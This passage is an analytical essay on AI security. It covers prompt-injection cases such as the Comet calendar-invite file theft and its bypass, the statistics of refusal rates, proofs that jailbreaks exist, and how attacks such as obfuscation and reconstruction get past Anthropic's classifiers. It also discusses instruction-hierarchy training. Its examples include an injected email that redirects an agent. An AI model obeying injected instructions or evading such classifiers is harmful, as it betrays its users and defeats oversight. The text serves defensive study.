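To write this down, let w be any sequence of commands from all the users of a system, and let see(u, w) be what the system shows user u after carrying out w. Let purge(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with group H if, for every sequence w and every user u in H,

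see(u, w) = see(u, purge(w))

Goguen and Meseguer also apply the definition to particular commands. Suppose the commands that create, change or delete a certain file do not interfere with u, and the file doesn't exist at the start. Then the system will always report to u that the file doesn't exist, whatever other people have done to it. They set aside the problems of checking who a user is and of a user who works out a secret from facts he is allowed to know.

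For prompt injection, let G be the strangers who write the web pages an agent reads, and H the people who receive mail from the agent. If G did not interfere with H, no web page could change any outgoing message. That would stop a hidden instruction from making the agent send the owner's files to a thief, but it would also stop the agent from emailing a colleague a summary of a page at the owner's request, since the summary has to depend on the page. A workable policy would have to be narrower, and might let the page affect the wording of the message but not the address it goes to.

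Clarkson and Schneider point out that noninterference is a property of a set of runs, not of a single run. They call such a property a hyperproperty. Whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system does in another run, the one with the commands deleted. Suppose one program always prints a secret bit and another always prints 1. If the secret is 1, both programs print the same thing, and only a second run with a different secret shows which one leaks.

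The same difficulty affects anyone who investigates an agent. Suppose a log records that the agent read a web page and then forwarded the sales figures. To tell whether this was an injection, an investigator needs to know whether the agent would have forwarded them if the page had been different. Rerunning the agent may not answer this, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs can differ without any outside influence. Goguen and Meseguer's definition assumes a machine that always does the same thing with the same input, and later researchers had to generalise it to machines whose behaviour can vary.

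Clarkson and Schneider's theory also covers averages. They consider a requirement that a system's mean response time, over all its runs, stay below one second. Very slow runs don't violate it if they are rare. Compliance is a property of the system as a whole, so it can't be judged from one run. The share of harmful requests that a model refuses is the same sort of property, and a model that refuses 99% of them can still give one answer that does terrible damage.

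### What a refusal rate averages

Testers measure a refusal rate by giving a model a set of forbidden requests, each one or more times, and judging what fraction of its replies are refusals. The rate is an average over the requests they chose, and it could be quite different for other requests or for the same requests written in another style.

Two models with the same average refusal rate can also fail in very different ways. Suppose one model refuses each of 100 test requests 99% of the time, failing at random, while another always refuses 99 of the requests and always answers the remaining one. Both score 99%. An attacker can get past the first model by repeating a request until it answers, but to get past the second he has to find the one request it answers, which will then work every time.

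Anderson had a low opinion of this sort of evidence. The Air Force used "tiger teams", groups of experts who tried to break into a system to test its security. He thought the results depended heavily on who was on the team. Fixing the flaw a successful team found gave no assurance that there weren't others. No team he knew of had yet failed, but if one did, he thought all anyone could conclude was that "the security state of the system is unknown". That is a little harsh, because a failed attack by skilled people is some evidence of security, and probability theory gives an idea of how much.

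### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Say each try at an attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a single try fails is 1 − p, and the chance that k tries in a row all fail is (1 − p)^k. So the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a defence stops 99 attacks in 100 and each try is independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and a more than 99% chance in 459. A person could make 459 tries in an afternoon, and a script could make them in minutes.

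The formula can also be used to set a target for p. If a developer expects someone to make 100,000 automated attempts and wants the chance of even one success to stay below 1%, p has to be below about one in ten million.

Showing that p is that low takes a very large number of tries. Suppose testers make n independent tries and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually find the value of p at which this probability falls to 5% and treat anything higher as implausible. For small p, that value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 600 tries and no successes, the true rate could still be about 0.5%, and at that rate an attacker has a 39% chance of getting through in 100 tries. To support a claim that p is at most one in ten million, testers would need about 30 million tries without a success.

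Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant and try to make it leak a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had written rules against revealing credentials or running commands because of anything in an email. People made 6,000 attempts, and nobody got the secret. By the 3/n rule, the success rate for attempts like these is probably below 0.05%, or one in 2,000. That's impressive for a defence made of training and a few written rules, but an attacker who can send 2,000 emails might still succeed.

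Both calculations assume that the tries are independent, which they rarely are. The second model above always answers the same one request in a hundred and refuses the rest, so someone who picks a request at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, not 63%. The formula overstates the danger from that person, but it badly understates the danger once anyone finds a request that works, because they can reuse it and share it.

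A clean test result is also weaker evidence when the tries aren't independent. If 600 tries are 30 ideas, each worded 20 slightly different ways, the tester may learn little more than from 30 tries. The bound then rises from 0.5% to 10%. A similar problem may affect Irarrázaval's challenge, where many of the 2,000 people probably knew the same tricks.

An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack until it works, is a bigger problem still. At a constant 1% chance per try, he would have just under a 40% chance of succeeding within 50 tries. If he started at 1% but learned enough from each refusal to add 0.1 percentage points to his chance on the next try, his chance within 50 tries would be about 83%. The increment is invented, and a real attacker might learn much faster or not at all. Whatever his rate of learning, the 3/n rule applies only to attacks drawn the same way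 as those in the test, and an adaptive attacker looks for attacks that the testers didn't draw.

However, a defender can make repeated tries harder. The formula sets no limit on the number of tries, but a company can limit how fast people send requests or close the accounts of those who send hostile ones. Irarrázaval's challenge cost him $500 in model fees, and Google suspended the assistant's account because so much mail was arriving. Limits like these reduce k without changing p.

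### Hard and soft boundaries

In the summer of 2025, soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT control of a web browser, the security researcher Michael Bargury distinguished hard boundaries, which ordinary software enforces, from soft ones, which depend on a model's training or instructions. Others have since adopted the terms from his essay, *Why Aren't We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*, which his company published under the Zenity Labs name.

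Bargury starts from the tools that programmers use against SQL injection. An analysis program marks every place where a visitor's text enters, every place where a command goes to the database, and every function that makes text harmless. It then searches for a route from entry to database that avoids those functions. For some systems, an engineer can prove that no such route exists. Nobody can trace text this way inside a language model. If an assistant reads a document and then searches the web, an outsider can see both events but can't tell whether the document supplied the search terms or whether instructions in it prompted the search.

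He grants that soft boundaries are useful in open settings, where nobody can describe the whole environment in advance, and he shows ChatGPT declining to save a malicious instruction that he had planted in a document. But he objects that they work only most of the time, and "Hackers don't care about what happens most of the time." He thinks a hard boundary fails because of a software bug, which somebody can fix, whereas a soft boundary will always have a counterexample. Finding one doesn't reveal a bug, he writes, because such failures are normal for a statistical system.

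He claims that there will always be a counterexample. He has seen many bypasses, but his essay contains no proof that every future model must have one. He mentions the best reply himself, which is that the labs are trying to build machines with very general intelligence, and such a machine might enforce a soft boundary strictly.

Willison also considers a protection inadequate if it stops most attacks but not all. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, with safeguards on, resisted 89% of the injection attacks in a test of about 600 scenarios. Willison commented at the time that letting one attack in ten through was "still really bad" and that "In application security, 99% is a failing grade." Later models do much better. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison complains that companies selling filters for language models tend to boast of catching 95% of attacks.

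Willison (2025) says that parameterised queries, used correctly, protect his systems completely against SQL injection. He gives this example in reply to people who often tell him that a 99% fix is worth having because no security fix is ever certain. If he forgets to parameterise a query and somebody reports it, he corrects the mistake and is completely protected again. He adds that if this defence worked only 99% of the time, nothing people do online that relies on a database would be safe.

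His standard suits cases where an attacker needs only one success and can easily make many attempts, but it suits other cases less well. If a filter stops 99% of the abusive messages that bored teenagers send to a chatbot, it prevents nearly all of the harm from that source. The 1% that gets through isn't disastrous, and the teenagers are unlikely to make 459 attempts.

### Does the distinction hold up?

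Cryptography seems to be a counterexample to the claim that security means a protection always holds. A lucky guess would let Eve defeat the message authentication code that protected Alice. If the code is 128 bits long, each guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right, or about 3 in 10^39. On a literal reading of Bargury's distinction, a defence that fails at random ought to be soft.

A cryptographer claims that any attacker with a feasible amount of computing power, whatever their method, has only a tiny chance of forging a message. The claim includes attackers who know the algorithm and attackers nobody has thought of yet. Someone who could test a trillion guesses a second for a century would still have only about one chance in 10^17 of finding the right code. A refusal rate, by contrast, covers only the attacks in the test. Cryptographers' claims usually depend on unproven assumptions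 about how hard certain mathematical problems are, and some trusted ciphers have turned out to be weak. But the claims still cover all feasible attackers, and other people can try to refute them.

So randomness isn't what makes a boundary soft. A developer can set a language model to always choose its most likely word, so that in principle the same prompt always gets the same reply. This would remove chance from its refusals but make them no more trustworthy, because nobody would know which of the countless possible prompts it answers.

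The complaint that hard boundaries also break is harder to dismiss. In 2025 researchers at Zenity found that a calendar invitation with hidden instructions could make Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, read files on its user's computer and send them to an attacker. Zenity reports that Perplexity responded with a textbook hard boundary, a block in the browser's code meant to stop the agent from opening local files whatever the model decided. In January 2026 Zenity tested the block and bypassed it by writing the file's address slightly differently. Perplexity released a second patch the same day.

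Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in its conclusion that companies should build hard boundaries first and add soft ones afterwards. The story also gives reason to doubt hard boundaries. The first patch was ordinary software, yet it didn't work as a hard boundary even on the day it shipped. Its makers had apparently blocked one way of writing the address but not every route to the file. Bargury likewise says that the hard boundaries in products from Microsoft, Salesforce and OpenAI hold until someone finds a bypass. He says even SQL injection is solved only as a technical problem, since programmers still have to apply the solution.

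Hard boundaries put developers in a better position after a failure. Perplexity's engineers could see which case their code had missed and fix it within hours, and they could in principle check the code to confirm that no other case remained. When a developer retrains a model against a newly reported attack, that attack may stop working, but the developer can't inspect the model to see how many similar ones are left. Hard boundaries also make an agent less useful, since an agent that can't open local files can't help its user with them. Bargury compares the method to a surgeon removing a whole organ to be safe, and he lists several such limits that AI companies had already dropped under market pressure.

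A safety engineer could fairly object to the contrast between "sometimes" and "always", because a protection that can fail may still be far more reliable than "most of the time" suggests. Regulators expect any failure that would destroy a large passenger aircraft to be extremely improbable, which in practice means about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through test flights alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers therefore argue from the design, working out how each part can fail and duplicating the critical ones. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours.

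That objection is correct. AI developers who report a 99% refusal rate as a safety result are describing how well their current methods work, not applying a lower standard that safety engineers have always accepted. A safety engineer would be as unhappy with the figure as Willison is.

Accidents and attacks still differ in whether failures can be treated as independent. Aircraft engineers work hard to ensure that two systems don't share a power supply or a flaw that could disable both, and can then multiply the probabilities of failure. An attacker who wants both to fail will look for whatever they still share. If a model's refusals and a safeguard classifier each miss one harmful request in a hundred, together they miss one in 10,000 only if their misses are independent, and an adaptive attacker will search for a request that gets past both.

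Some claims about a protection cover everything an attacker could do within stated limits, while others cover only what testers tried. This difference in scope remains even though the objections above refute both the slogan about safety and security and a strict opposition between certainty and chance. A soft boundary could earn the trust people place in a cipher if someone bounded its failure rate against every feasible attack, but even a very high refusal rate doesn't provide such a bound.

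A claim of the wider kind also needs an exact description of the bad thing, and here jailbreaks and prompt injection begin to differ. Alpern and Schneider's definition requires an identifiable point at which the bad thing happens. If an agent may pay only the accounts on a list, that point is any payment to another account, and a few lines of code can check every payment. If a chatbot must never help anyone make a weapon, the help may be spread over twenty harmless-looking answers, and no code can identify the answer at which the help became too much.

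## Can a model be made to resist every jailbreak?

Several groups of theorists have published proofs, each under its own assumptions, that better training and filters can't stop every jailbreak. Anthropic has nevertheless built classifiers that skilled testers need many hours to defeat. These results are compatible because the proofs establish that a successful attack exists, not how hard it is to find.

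### Proofs that some attack will work

A language model learns from text by all sorts of writers and can continue a page in the manner of any of them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn this observation into mathematics by treating the trained model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

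Here P is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the ill-behaved and well-behaved parts, and α is the ill-behaved part's share before any prompt. Refusal training can make α tiny, but the theorem assumes α stays above zero. It also assumes that the ill-behaved part behaves badly whatever the prompt, and that its sentences remain distinguishable from those of the well-behaved part.

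The proof depends on how these shares change as the model reads. Each sentence that an ill-behaved writer is more likely to write increases the weight on P₋, and these increases multiply. Suppose α is one in a billion, and each sentence of a prompt is 150 times as likely under P₋ as under P₊. After four sentences the ill-behaved part's share is about a third, and after five it is nearly 99%.

In general, an attacker needs a prompt of no more than

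(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences to bring the model's average behaviour, on a scale from −1 to 1, within ε of the ill-behaved part's level. The number β measures how easy it is to tell the two parts apart, and is about 5 in the example above. Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, training that makes the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about one and a half sentences to the prompt.

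Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B chat, a fairly small model from Meta, using prompts written by a copy that they had trained to be disagreeable. The model stopped behaving well after about three sentences, and adding an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They used the disagreeable copy as a stand-in for the model's own ill-behaved part, if it has one, because nobody knows how to extract that part.

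The formula counts sentences, which is a poor guide to how much work an attacker must do. To build the prompt as the proof does, the attacker needs a source of text that already sounds like P₋. Rude text is easy to find, but someone who could write pages of expert weapons advice would have little need for the model. The theorem also covers only the model, without a separate classifier reading the prompt, and a classifier should catch a prompt full of openly bad text. Finally, α may be zero for some abilities, since a model that never learned a piece of chemistry has no ill-behaved part that can teach it.

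A separate filter is therefore the obvious next defence. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) asks whether any filter could reliably judge text by its meaning. They start with Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that rules out any general procedure for always determining whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory, but they point to the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the practical problem is hard anyway.

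Their second proof does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can disguise its answer in any reversible way the user describes, such as by encrypting it, and that a disguised text is still forbidden if the reader can recover a forbidden text from it. For any innocent answer, such as a soup recipe, some reversible disguise would turn a forbidden text into exactly that answer. The filter can't rule out that the user knows how to reverse the disguise, so it has to block the answer. It must therefore permit everything or nothing.

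The proof is weakest where it assumes that a filter must block any answer that could be a disguise. A filter that is allowed occasional mistakes doesn't have to, because almost everyone who receives a soup recipe wants only the recipe. The proof also concerns a filter that sees only the answer. One that also reads the prompt may find the instructions for the disguise, although Glukhov and colleagues reply that these could take the form of a program whose result nobody can know without running it. Models also make mistakes when they transform text, unless they can use a tool that runs code. The proof doesn't measure how hard any of this would be for an attacker.

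Their last argument concerns an attack that needs no disguise. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them, consists of functions that each have ordinary uses. A user can ask for these functions in separate conversations and put them together himself. Each answer is harmless on its own, so even a filter that judged single answers perfectly would allow them all. The method is more useful to a competent criminal than to a novice because the user has to know how the functions fit together, though the model may be able to tell him that too. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should borrow from computer security by controlling who has access and monitoring what users do, since filters alone are not enough.

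*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines filters that have much less computing power than the model they guard. Most filters do, because a company would otherwise pay to run two large models to get one answer. The paper's proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, a form of encryption that anyone can open, but only after a long calculation that can't be split among many computers.

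The calculation is to square a number repeatedly and find the remainder after dividing by n, which is the product of two primes. For example, let n be 77 and start from 2. Ten squarings give 2^1024, which leaves a remainder of 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. The remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps, and 1024 leaves 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2^4, or 16. With a large enough n, nobody knows how to find the primes in a reasonable time, so everyone except the person who chose them has to do all the squarings.

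An attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key, and hides the result in an ordinary-looking prompt. Text-generating software uses random numbers to choose each word. An encrypted message looks random, so the attacker can use it in place of those numbers. Anyone without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot statistically distinguish the resulting prompt from an innocent one. The model has enough time, so it recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

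The attack requires a model that looks for hidden puzzles in its users' choice of words. The theorem shows only that such a model can exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They answer that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people regarded as a theoretical curiosity until a thief used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million. The warning is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that Claude or ChatGPT can be attacked this way. If such a model did exist, writing the hidden prompt would take about as long as writing an innocent one.

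They also prove a result about output filters, which holds even for a filter with more computing power than the model. It applies when the harm in an answer is itself hard to recognise, as in their example of a complicated business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain clients. Where harm is easy to recognise, they say, an output filter is trivial to build. Detailed instructions for making a known poison seem much closer to the easy case.

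### The same words from an attacker and a defender

Suppose a hospital's network administrator asks a model how to exploit a known flaw in old server software so she can check that her repair worked. A thief who wants the hospital's records sends the same question, word for word. Any filter that sees only the text has to treat both requests the same way.

If 990 administrators and 10 thieves send that question, answering it helps the thieves and refusing it fails the administrators. A larger classifier or more training data can't improve on this choice, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups. Anyone, including a thief, can claim to work for the hospital. Facts that would separate them, such as a verified employer or permission to test a particular network, come from outside the conversation.

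This is a problem of specification, which comes before robustness. If the policy allows the question, the thief gets his answer without a jailbreak, but a model that perfectly enforces a policy forbidding it will refuse the administrator. So "resisting every jailbreak" can mean very different things depending on what the developer forbids, and for requests like this one no policy is right for everybody.

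Models are easier to guard against misuse in some subjects than in others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) gives example rules that permit explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. Few people have an honest reason to ask a chatbot for that kind of help, so refusing it does little harm. Computer security is harder because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. Even in chemistry there is some harm, since Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

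### How Anthropic trains and runs its classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests, rather than every jailbreak. Their threat model is a person without scientific training who wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He needs reliable answers, because he can't spot a mistake, and detailed help with nearly every step. An attack that works once on one question is therefore of limited use to him.

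A model without refusal training writes the synthetic examples that train the classifiers, and another model removes any refusals that still appear. Software then makes many variants of each example by translating it, rewording it or adding known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic also uses a language model to generate new attacks, and it adds ordinary questions from contractors so that the training data includes plenty of harmless text.

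The 2025 system used one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's answer, and it cut an answer off if the second classifier's estimate of harm passed a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless answers, so a robustness figure means little without the refusal rate at the same threshold.

In its first large public test, reported in January 2025, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a commercial product.

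The most successful testers mostly reworded questions to sound innocent, or got very long answers that scored well because of their length. Sharma and colleagues think these answers were less useful than their scores suggested. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a software bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

They then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and running the model took 23.7% more compute. The test included techniques left out of the training data, which is good evidence that the classifiers had learned more than a list of known tricks, but nobody was adapting those attacks to the new version.

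### The attacks that forced a redesign

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the two-classifier design when Anthropic's researchers tested it further. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a forbidden request through harmless material and has the model reassemble it. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer so that it makes sense only to someone who has seen the prompt. Obfuscation works because the output classifier was not given the prompt, a weakness that Glukhov and colleagues had described in theory.

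Disguises can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right on a set of difficult science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of these kinds. Cunningham and colleagues weren't much reassured, because the gap between the two attacks suggested that someone could find a third that reduced the model's capability less.

Their fix was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It worked better but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they screened exchanges with a cheaper classifier first and sent only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The final version replaces the cheaper classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that checks the main model's internal activations for signs of harmful content. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost nothing to the running cost. Ball and colleagues'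 theorems don't cover this design, because they assume a filter without access to the model's internals.

This time the testers had eight forbidden questions. In the table, a vulnerability is high-risk if it let them get answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
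|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and hard to dispute, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system were no stronger than the older design, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Most of the improvement in the refusal rate didn't come from the new architecture. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but their own updated version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

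Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The previous version had passed the same test, but according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it using substantial effort and automated tools.

The next results were worse for the defenders. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports results for this method on three Claude models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With 25 harmful biology prompts, between 92% and 100% of attempts got past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, and the models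 lost less than 5% of their capability. Cunningham and colleagues had been right to worry about an attack that did less damage to a model's capabilities. Twenty-five prompts on one subject is a small test, but the result is too lopsided to be due to chance.

### Hours to a jailbreak

In its first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer model. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

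The improvement is also uneven. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said his team needed only about ten minutes to get past safeguards on requests that companies have given less attention. Even among the latest models, some companies' safeguards held for about 30 minutes and others' for about five hours. Companies have focused on a few subjects they consider especially dangerous, and a model that resists requests about biological weapons may not resist requests about fraud or harassment.

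Hacking is one of those priority subjects, but the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 didn't last much longer. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in spring 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that by August somebody had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that anyone can look up.

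These times are useful for comparing models attacked by the same team with the same tools, but AISI's six hours and the 30 hours in Anthropic's test come from different people attacking different systems on different subjects. The times are much less useful for predicting how long a defence will last, because a good automated method can replace days of skilled work with paid computing time, and once one person has found a jailbreak, others need only the time it takes to copy it.

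### Slow, costly and detectable

Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust, and few people who build safeguards would now claim otherwise. Developers aim instead to make jailbreaks take a lot of time and resources to find, detect people looking for them, and fix each weakness before many others can exploit it. Sharma and colleagues compare layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. On a sample of attacks from their 2025 test, refusal training alone let 14% through. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

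Monitoring makes repeated attempts risky for the attacker. If a method needs 500 blocked attempts before it succeeds, and each one carries a 1% chance that the company closes the account, an attacker has less than a 1% chance of finishing on a single account. Automated attacks tend to produce many blocked attempts, so a company that watches for bursts of them has a good chance of noticing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI sending a model thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. But closing accounts only slows down an attacker who can open a thousand of them and carry what he learns from one to the next.

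This combination offers real protection against the untrained person in Anthropic's threat model. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. If he needs detailed answers for all of ten steps, his chance of getting them is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which would be false with a universal jailbreak, since an attack that worked on the first step would probably work on the rest. The protection therefore lasts only while no such jailbreak is in circulation, so fixing jailbreaks quickly matters as much as having a strong classifier.

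Experts are harder to stop because they may need help with only one or two steps, can check the answers themselves, and can divide the work into questions that each look harmless, as Glukhov and colleagues describe. Someone with a laboratory and a plan might send too few suspicious requests for monitoring to detect.

A government or a well-funded criminal group can afford to search for a jailbreak. Six hours of specialist work, or even several hundred, costs very little compared with a serious cyberattack. Making the search take 40 times as much effort will deter many people, but not these attackers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* similarly concludes that attackers with ample resources can evade deployed safeguards and keep nearly all of a model's performance.

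The aim also depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who uses a model as an agent to break into a network needs it to keep working for hours, so a company that notices after ten minutes can still prevent most of the damage. But someone who wants one page of instructions has it as soon as the model writes it. The company can't take the page back, though it can close the account and tell the police, which may be valuable.

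### Can a few examples block a whole class?

Rapid repair is much more useful if one report lets a company stop all similar attacks. Google keeps jailbreaks out of its vulnerability-reporting programme because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and say that some methods let defenders use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They make this claim in a single sentence and don't support it with an experiment there.

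Anthropic's work gives them some support. Its training software turns each example into many variants, and the 2025 classifiers stopped most attacks of kinds missing from the training data. The exchange classifier also addressed a whole class of attacks by making it harder to use disguises that relied on hiding the prompt from the output classifier.

Even so, that repair required a new design, which is closer to Google's description than to a few examples. Attackers can also combine classes of attack. A company that has dealt with ten techniques one at a time still faces 45 possible pairs, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's own evidence indicates that combinations of simple techniques can work very well. A classifier that recognises one technique may catch every pair that includes it, or the second technique may hide the first from the classifier.

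The two sides may also mean different things by a fix. A company can probably stop a reported attack, and many close variants, within days. Showing that the whole class of attacks is gone would require testing by new attackers who know about the fix and have time to work around it. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI broke them, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

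## Can a model learn to ignore injected instructions?

A model that resisted every jailbreak could still obey instructions in a stranger's email, because the email may ask for something ordinary. To resist prompt injection, a model has to learn whose instructions to follow. Developers have trained models to do this since at least 2024, and in their own tests attackers now succeed much less often. Over the same period, researchers who put enough effort into attacking such defences have broken nearly all of them.

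### Ranking the sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) sets out OpenAI's approach. It compares the language models of the time to a computer that gives every program full control of the machine, because a line on a web page had as much power over them as a line from the application's developer. The paper proposes ranking the sources, much as the harmony guide does, with the developer first, the user second and tool output last.

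Some lower-ranked instructions are legitimate. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the chatbot should do so. If the customer tells it to sell him a car for a dollar, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't sensibly continue.

Wallace and colleagues taught this with two kinds of synthetic example. For instructions that fit together, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into its parts ("write a poem", "use Spanish", "use 20 lines"), placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the developer. For instructions that conflict, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In one example, the developer asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text is itself an instruction to print a greeting. The correct answer lists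 the verbs in that instruction.

In training for web browsing, a second model inserted instructions into search results and was rewarded whenever it confused the first model. The first model learned to give the answer it would have given without the inserted text.

Wallace and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a version that had similar training but none of these examples. Robustness improved on every main test, by up to 63%. It also improved, by up to 34%, on kinds of attack that they had deliberately left out of the training data, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than a browser. That suggests the model had learned something more general than how to resist the specific attacks it was trained on. But it also refused more harmless requests that merely looked like attacks, and they wrote that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful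 attacks.

Their training treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore, which is a large simplification. An agent can't always ignore them. A user who says "install this program by following the steps on its website" has given the website some of his authority. The agent should follow the installation steps but not a further step that uploads his passwords. Both have the same rank, so the agent can tell them apart only by judging what the user wanted.

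OpenAI has continued with the method. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) explain that this training is hard to get right because a model may fail a test by following instructions badly in general, not by ranking them wrongly, and may learn to pass by refusing too much. They trained GPT-5-Mini on a new set of conflicting instructions while a program generated new attacks, and its average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In academic work, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a finer ranking with five levels. It also treats some violations as more serious than others, since a web page that overrides a safety rule does more damage than one that overrides a formatting preference.

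### Training against an automated attacker

A training set can contain only the attacks somebody has thought of, so developers now also train models to invent new ones. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a system for Atlas, a web browser in which an agent can read pages, click and type for the user.

The attacker is itself a language model. OpenAI trains it by reinforcement learning, rewarding attacks that work so that it becomes more likely to produce similar ones. Before it commits to an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a record of what the agent did and how it reasoned. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again, several times. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses before they do. OpenAI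 then trains a new version of the agent to ignore the attacks that worked, and the attacker starts on that version.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that hadn't appeared in human testing or outside reports. OpenAI had already given all Atlas users a newly trained agent when it published the post. The post is good evidence that the attacker works, but it gives no success rates from before and after the update, so it doesn't show how much safer the agent became.

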